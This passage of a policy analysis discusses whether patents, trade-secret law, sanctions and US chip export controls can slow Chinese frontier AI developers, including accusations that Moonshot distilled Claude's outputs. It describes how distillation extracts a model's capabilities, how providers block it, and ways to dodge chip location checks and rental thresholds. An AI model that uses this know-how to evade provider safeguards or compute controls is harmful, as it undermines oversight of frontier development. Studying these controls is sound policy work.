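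A court in Wuhan soon went further in a case between the phone maker Xiaomi and the American patent owner InterDigital. It ordered InterDigital to withdraw or suspend its request for an injunction in India and not to seek one anywhere else in the world. The Chinese courts could weaken foreign patents without any power over foreign judges, because the patent owners had business in China to lose.

The WTO panel mostly sided with China, reasoning that TRIPS requires each member to protect patents only within its own legal system. The arbitrators reversed this in July 2025. They held that a member must also not frustrate other members' protection of intellectual property in their own territories, and that China's policy had interfered with owners' rights to exclude others and to grant licences. The EU lost its separate argument under Article 44.

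South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises the award for departing from the established reading of TRIPS and narrowing governments' freedom to set their own policies. A rights holder might try to extend the award to AI, arguing that a country with a broad exception for training frustrates copyright in other countries. That argument seems weak, because Japan, which has such an exception, does not punish anyone for suing in Germany.

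China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn its antisuit policy on 23 September 2025. ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy ‘to the extent that it ever existed’* (2026) quotes the court in its title. China IPR's *China’s ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) calls compliance partial, because Chinese courts still publish material praising the old antisuit orders. The EU is also pursuing a second case, over Chinese courts setting worldwide patent royalties without both sides' consent. The WTO set up a panel for it in March 2026.

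European courts, like Chinese ones, have also put pressure on foreign litigation. In 2025 a German division of the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries, issued an order to protect its proceedings between InterDigital and Amazon from interference, and the English High Court responded with an order of its own.

### Why states often comply

China's behaviour is also good evidence that states do not ignore intellectual property whenever it suits them. Chinese courts do not appear to have issued any anti-suit injunctions in these patent cases since the EU complained in February 2022, according to Rouse's *Chinese SEP practices under WTO challenge*. If so, they stopped more than three years before China lost the case. In an earlier case, the United States complained in 2007 about Chinese enforcement of intellectual property, and China also changed its practice, adopting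 revised customs rules three days before its March 2010 deadline (Intellectual Property Watch's *China tells WTO obligations fulfilled on IP dispute case* (2010)).

Chinese companies now own valuable patents abroad. Applicants from China have filed more international patent applications than those from any other country since 2019. In late 2024, Huawei asked the Unified Patent Court for protection against an anti-suit injunction that the American company Netgear was seeking. Because Chinese companies rely on foreign courts, their government has something to lose if every country starts to disregard foreign patents.

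China has also had specialised patent courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou since 2014, and a national appeals tribunal since 2019. They sometimes rule for foreign owners in valuable cases. Novo Nordisk announced in *China's Supreme People's Court delivers a positive ruling* (2025) that the court had upheld its patent on semaglutide, the drug whose patents Russia was overriding. The patent had less than three months left, though, so the ruling cost Chinese manufacturers little. Even Russia still enforces some patents. Its Supreme Court reinstated a competition authority's order against Axelpharm, a Russian company that had brought a generic drug to market too early (Wolters Kluwer's *Russia*).

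This evidence makes open defiance less likely than the Russian decree alone would suggest, at least from a country with large patent holdings and export markets. Such a country has reason to pay foreign patent owners because it wants its own patents protected abroad, but it can pay them and still continue development. China, for example, could comply fully with TRIPS by authorising a developer to use a foreign training method for public purposes and setting a reasonable royalty.

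## Copying AI models through their outputs: the dispute between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States accused Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The dispute is the closest available test of whether intellectual property can restrain a developer backed by a rival state. The test is imperfect because Moonshot AI, the Beijing company at the centre of the dispute, is private. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

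### How distillation works

A developer asks a strong model, the teacher, many questions and keeps the useful answers. It then trains another model, the student, to answer in the same way. Reuters describes a small example from November 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

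A developer that distils its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers. If a teacher is shown a picture of a husky, it might assign 90% to "dog" and 9% to "wolf", and the student learns from this that huskies look like wolves. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text. If the text includes the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn how to work through a problem as well as what the answer is, so several American developers hide most of their models' reasoning.

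Distillation mostly transfers skill at the kinds of task the teacher model is asked to do, such as writing code. The student model does not get the teacher's weights and still needs its own broad training. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the total would be 6.8 billion, or about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2. But a little good data can matter a lot late in training, when a developer refines a model for particular tasks. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by Asia Times, conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

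Anthropic argues that copied models are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. If so, safety conditions that one developer accepts may disappear when another copies its model.

### Four possible lawsuits

An American developer could bring four kinds of claim against a company that distilled its model without permission. No such suit against a Chinese developer had become public by early December 2026.

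Copyright is the weakest legal claim against distillation. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and no human wrote Claude's answers. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023, but it gave the right to the user who wrote the prompts. In a distillation case, that user would be working for the accused company. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it.

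The accused company could also plead fair use and cite the Justice Department's statement supporting OpenAI. The plaintiff would have to rely on the ROSS decision, in which the court rejected the fair use defense of a company that had copied from a competitor to build a substitute for the competitor's product. That argument would be awkward for a developer that defends its own training as fair use.

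A claim for breach of contract fits the facts better, since both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to train competing models. But if the account belongs to a reseller, the company that trains on the answers may never have accepted the terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce terms that forbid copying unprotected material, as Henderson and Lemley pointed out. A developer that won would normally recover only its loss, which is hard to calculate when the customer paid for every answer.

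Selling the answers weakens a developer's trade secret claim, and questioning a product looks a lot like reverse engineering, which is lawful. But the federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening accounts under false names might qualify. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to take a huge number of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation of the database behind them, even though anyone could ask for a single quote. A developer could make the same argument about millions of answers, and a stronger one about reasoning it had hidden. It would still have to identify the secret precisely and prove that the competitor used it.

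The last possibility is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose, so a customer does not violate it merely by breaking a rule against distillation. A company that returns after being banned is more likely to be liable. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held a firm liable for collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. Even then, compensation would be tiny compared with the value of a frontier model, because the Act mainly covers damage to computers and the cost of responding to the intrusion.

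A developer that won its case would then have to enforce the judgment against a company based in China. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who stole a secret, or benefited from it, are overseas. The weights of Moonshot's disputed model, Kimi K3, are also downloadable, and no injunction could recall the copies already on other people's computers.

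The plaintiff could instead sue American companies that run the model, because trade secret law covers people who knowingly use secrets that someone else misappropriated. But those companies are also potential customers. Uber and Airbnb are among the large firms that have acknowledged using Chinese models, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

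### From breach of terms to theft

The public dispute over Moonshot began on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and never used the word "theft" in the post. It complained that these companies had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell Claude in China.

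On 22 April a committee of the House of Representatives advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued the memorandum on distillation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The Indian Express reports that Kratsios then said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* describes the accusation as one of "industrial-scale" theft of intellectual property.

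On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' distillation became theft of intellectual property.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry replied that the American claims "lack factual basis and legal grounds", as quoted in The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

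The ministry has a point about the law, because the four legal claims are uncertain. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid distillation of theirs. But Meta.mk's *Американските компании за вештачка интелигенција велат дека кинеските имитатори брзо ги стигнуваат* reports that Elon Musk, testifying in a California court in April, acknowledged that his own AI company had used distillation.

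How much Claude contributed to Kimi K3 is unknown. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one Chinese developer's work. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

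In September the US government took two positions that are in tension. On September 1 the Justice Department told the court in the OpenAI litigation that training on other people's writing is fair use. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that on September 8 three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The positions are compatible if the wrong was deceiving a provider to get access, since the Justice Department left open how a developer may acquire its data. But in that case the complaint is closer to fraud than to the theft of something Anthropic owns.

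China's commerce ministry answered the next day. It called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

There is little sign that the accusations deterred anyone at first. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July and more than 151 million to Alibaba. The Moonshot figure is almost seven times the one Anthropic announced in February, but the true increase could be smaller, because the two counts may cover periods of different lengths and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such exchanges.

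Reuters published an investigation on 17 November, based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, where companies were writing software to automate it and specialist workers were preparing the training material. In January, eight Chinese government agencies had published a policy package supporting distillation for industrial uses. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal.

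Two details in the Reuters report suggest that the accusation of theft has had some effect. When US officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have also recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output. The developers may be more worried about American sanctions than about Anthropic's rights, but either worry could make them more careful.

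As far as is publicly known, the United States had not imposed the threatened penalties by early December. Zhou (2026) wrote in mid-October, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, that the United States had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, Reuters still described Bessent's words as a threat.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The United States has had more success against an individual in California. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, while dealing secretly with one Chinese technology company and founding another, Shanghai Zhisuan. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI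 files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that a San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years.

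In August Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for what Ding had done. The Justice Department is appealing the decision on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing the conviction.

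The Ding case had nearly every advantage that a case against Moonshot would lack. Ding worked in California and owed Google a duty of confidence. The stolen files were plainly secret, and investigators could match them to Google's own copies. Even so, more than three years passed between his last upload and his sentence, and a prison term cannot undo whatever people in China learned from the files.

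### Theft as a ground for sanctions

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities: Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan; and three businesses linked to MiraclePlus. The department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

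The law required this finding. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners who take part in or profit from trade secret theft that poses a significant threat to US security or the economy. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. Because no court has to find a theft first, the government could use the Act against Moonshot on a trade secret theory that no judge has tested, though it would still have to name a secret that Moonshot took.

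The other measures that Washington has threatened or adopted do not depend on intellectual property at all.

| Measure | Must the government allege theft? | Used over distillation by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under the 2023 Act | Yes | No, though used over Google's trade secrets |
| Entity List | No | No |
| Sanctions under emergency powers | No | No |
| Licensing rule for computing power abroad | No | In force since 19 November, whether or not a company distils |

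Z.AI, another of the accused developers, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 because the US government said it had helped to modernise China's military. The listing did not depend on who owns a model's outputs.

Supporters of the government's approach can reply that a charge of theft still helps to justify and organise such measures. Just Security makes the best case for this argument. The House bill would require regular assessments of who is distilling American models and a public list of the companies responsible. That would give officials evidence to show allies and Congress, and it would give the president something to bargain with. Some coordination has already begun. In April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

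The reply is at least partly right, because in the Ding case a property claim led to financial sanctions on companies that no US court could easily reach. But the penalty was mild. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Chinese investors can still fund them. The same penalty would hurt Moonshot more, since in July it was preparing to list in Hong Kong after a funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion.

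For someone who wants to slow frontier AI, the larger difficulty is that Chinese developers could avoid such a penalty without slowing down. Just Security suggests that the administration could hold back if the developers stopped their campaigns and made verifiable commitments. Moonshot could do both and keep building frontier models with its own data. A charge of theft gives the United States a reason to stop the copying, but not to object to a Chinese model built without Claude's outputs.

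So far, the American companies' own defences have done the most to slow the Chinese developers. Zhou reports Anthropic's estimate that new safeguards cut the amount of reasoning others could extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. Anthropic could add these without going to court because it controls its own service. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date, partly because of such safeguards.

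In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the defences to affect mostly the refinement of models between major releases. Chan thinks the restrictions on computing power will matter more for the large training runs behind the flagship models.

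## Controls on computing power

A developer can copy a rival's answers or read about its methods, but it has to buy or rent chips. For that reason, many people who want to govern AI start with compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument its standard form. They list four features that set compute apart from the other things AI needs:

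1. Detectability. AI chips work in large data centres that draw a great deal of power, which makes them hard to hide.
2. Excludability. Two companies can use the same algorithm at once, but not the same chip, so a seller or a government can keep chips away from someone.
3. Quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform. Nobody can count talent that way.
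4. Concentrated supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

The six conditions a patent must meet to stop a developer can also be applied to chips.

| Condition | Patent on a training method | Control on chips |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot easily do without it | It can often change the method | It needs thousands of chips, but may rent, smuggle or replace them |
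| The holder can detect the use | Training happens out of sight | Sales and data centres are visible, resale and rental less so |
| The holder wants to withhold it | Most owners want payment | A government may, but the chipmaker wants to sell |
| A stop comes in time | Usually after years in court | Within days, except for chips already delivered |
| The government does not override it | It can authorise the use | It holds the power itself and can change its mind |
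| It reaches the place of work | Only in the country that granted it | Almost anywhere, except for chips made without US technology |

Chip controls work much faster than patents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a new rule on 15 November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. By 26 November, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. A patent owner would need more than four years to complete a trial and an appeal, even on the faster of the two timetables estimated earlier. BIS can move quickly because the export control statute lets it issue a final rule without consulting the public first, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) notes.

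### How the US export controls work

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS replaced the connection-speed criterion with performance density, roughly a chip's performance divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

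BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,370, below the lower threshold of 2,400 that applies to some chips.

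US export controls reach further abroad than a US patent owner's rights. The foreign direct product rule applies them to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so they can cover a sale from Taiwan to China that US law would not normally govern. BIS added to the rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A controlled chip also remains under US control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

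Anyone who wants to send controlled goods to a company on the Entity List needs a licence. BIS added 13 companies to the list in October 2023 for their work on AI and chips, and the law firm Kelley Drye counts another 140 additions in December 2024. The list covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could get around it by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS therefore adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended the licence requirement to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which BIS would add together. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks.

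None of this clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule is aimed at this trade. It works as follows:

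1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way.
2. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share their workloads.
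3. The duty stays with the hardware. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs permission, even if someone else imported the chips.
4. The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.
5. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

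Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now maintains that supplying chips abroad for such rentals has been illegal since 2023. A data centre operator could argue in court that BIS is using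 a power it had asked Congress to grant. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### Reversals since 2025

The US government has changed direction repeatedly.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which requires licences for advanced chips worldwide | Tighter |
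| April 2025 | The government requires licences to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The White House allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule takes effect | Tighter |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case | Looser |
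| May 2026 | BIS states that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences | Tighter |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 | Looser |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule on foreign data centres takes effect and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a system that favoured 18 countries, limited how many chips many others could receive, and controlled exports of advanced models' weights. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but BIS dropped the rule before then.

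The non-enforcement announcement created a new gap in the controls. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports doubts about whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. The guidance of 31 May 2026 was meant to close that gap. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the licence requirement had existed since November 2023 and never lapsed.

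The H200 decision went furthest in China's favour. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and calculates as fast, so it is also far above the 2023 threshold. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse such sales. It now reviews them case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote access.

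BIS gave up the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. In return, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other materials that American manufacturers need, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025). The small company in the invented patent example has to turn down $430 million a training run, while the US government was offered trade concessions and accepted them.

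### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers

The most specific evidence concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer accused of distilling Claude. It rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign data centres. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with the company says that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K4 would normally follow in about January 2027, but the source now expects it around the middle of that year.

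A six-month delay at a leading Chinese developer is a greater restraint than any patent has imposed. Moonshot has also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

However, the forecast comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete loss of foreign compute, which the rule does not impose. BIS may grant licences. Moonshot could also stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. It could use them to run experiments or serve customers, but it could not easily train a single large model across them, because BIS would count together any centres that shared a workload.

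Shortages had affected Chinese developers before, more in running models than in training them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in mid-2025 that Moonshot had acknowledged users' complaints that Kimi K2 was slow, and that DeepSeek had reportedly postponed a model to avoid the same problem. A developer that can train a good model but cannot serve many customers earns less from it and has less to spend on the next one.

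### Evidence that they do not

Despite four years of controls, Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Kimi K3 had prompted similar doubts in July. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* describes a company of about 300 people whose model came close to the best American ones. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributed this partly to a very talented team, but he also noted that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

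That second point makes the three-month gap hard to interpret. Moonshot built its models while renting was still possible, so the gap reflects controls that had a large loophole. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months now that the United States has restricted rentals and American developers have made distillation harder. If K4 still arrives on time, that would be good evidence that the controls are ineffective.

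Smuggling also weakens export controls. According to Mint, banned chips worth $1 billion entered China between April and July 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would buy 25,000 H100s, nearly enough for one frontier training run, though a single developer is unlikely to have them all. More recently, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, has faced allegations of diverting chips to China.

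Distillation can make up for some of the compute a developer lacks, but the developer still needs chips for its own broad training. As Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distill, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models.

### Checking where chips are

According to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*, the chairmen of three US House committees asked Congress on 12 November 2026 to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require chips to report their location.

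One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

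The method is simple enough to use on existing chips, but it is imprecise and depends on cooperation. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Governments could require the check by law and treat chips that stop replying as missing.

Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. An H100 in Malaysia passes the check even if a company in Beijing is renting it. And the checks give foreign buyers a reason to buy from other suppliers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors or tracking functions.

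### Capping training runs

Export controls limit who gets chips. A training cap would instead forbid anyone, including American developers, to train a model with more than a set number of computing operations. *The Closing Window*, a paper on halting frontier development, proposes such caps.

Existing laws use compute thresholds mainly to decide who has to report or follow safety rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report any cluster of chips in a single data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California also sets its training threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25.

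A regulator can estimate a training run's compute from the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s. The developer's records would supply most of this information, and an inspector could compare them with electricity bills and chip purchases. Engineers have proposed chips that work in large groups only with a licence, but no manufacturer is known to sell AI chips that enforce a training cap.

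It is less clear which computing power a regulator should count. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor. By that estimate, GPT-5 would have met a cap on pretraining alone more easily than its predecessor.

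Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The differences in score came from training after pretraining.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use loss to set common limits for themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but identified three drawbacks. He warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather judge a model by several measures, including its final abilities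 and how well it can evade monitoring.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the number needed falls about sixfold a year. If that continues, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now.

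The table extends this calculation, assuming H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The last column uses 750 chips, just under the limit for a foreign data centre to serve a Chinese company without a licence.

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s for a 90-day run | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 1.8 years |
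| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 107 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 18 days |

In a little over two years, a developer could train a model equivalent to today's 10^26-operation model in 90 days without exceeding the export threshold. It would first have to discover or copy better training methods, and some of them may work only at a large scale, so the computing power needed could fall more slowly than this. It could also fall faster, because AI models now do part of the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an outside assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

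Thresholds set at 10^26 operations already miss important models. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of it, after which legislators would have to lower the threshold again.

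backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for any plan to slow AI by monitoring large clusters, because dangerous models may soon fit in clusters that nobody monitors. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0, one of its most capable models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26. If so, a secret attempt to match it would still need tens of thousands of H100s, and inspectors could probably find those.

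Nesov's reply is convincing for 2026 but will not remain so for long if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year. Sastry and colleagues had already warned that governments would have to revise thresholds as algorithms and hardware improved.

A cap could slow frontier development even if it never stopped it. If developers would otherwise quadruple the compute in their largest runs each year, roughly the historical rate Sastry and colleagues give, and efficiency improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year. Under a fixed cap, only the sixfold efficiency gain would remain, so a year's progress would take about 21 months. That is a large gain for a government that wants more time to prepare, provided the cap applies to every leading developer.

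### Whom the controls restrain

The United States has not applied such a cap to its own developers. Its export controls restrain foreign developers, and the November 2026 rule exempts American recipients from the new licence requirement in the five named countries. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the United States is committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology. When chips are scarce, one that Nvidia may not sell in China can go to a data centre in Texas. The controls may therefore change who leads frontier development without slowing it.

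Supporters of restraint could answer that a longer lead makes it safer to slow down. If American developers were nine months ahead instead of three, they could pause for six months and still have today's lead. But the export controls neither require nor reward a pause, so developers would have to choose one while also competing with each other.

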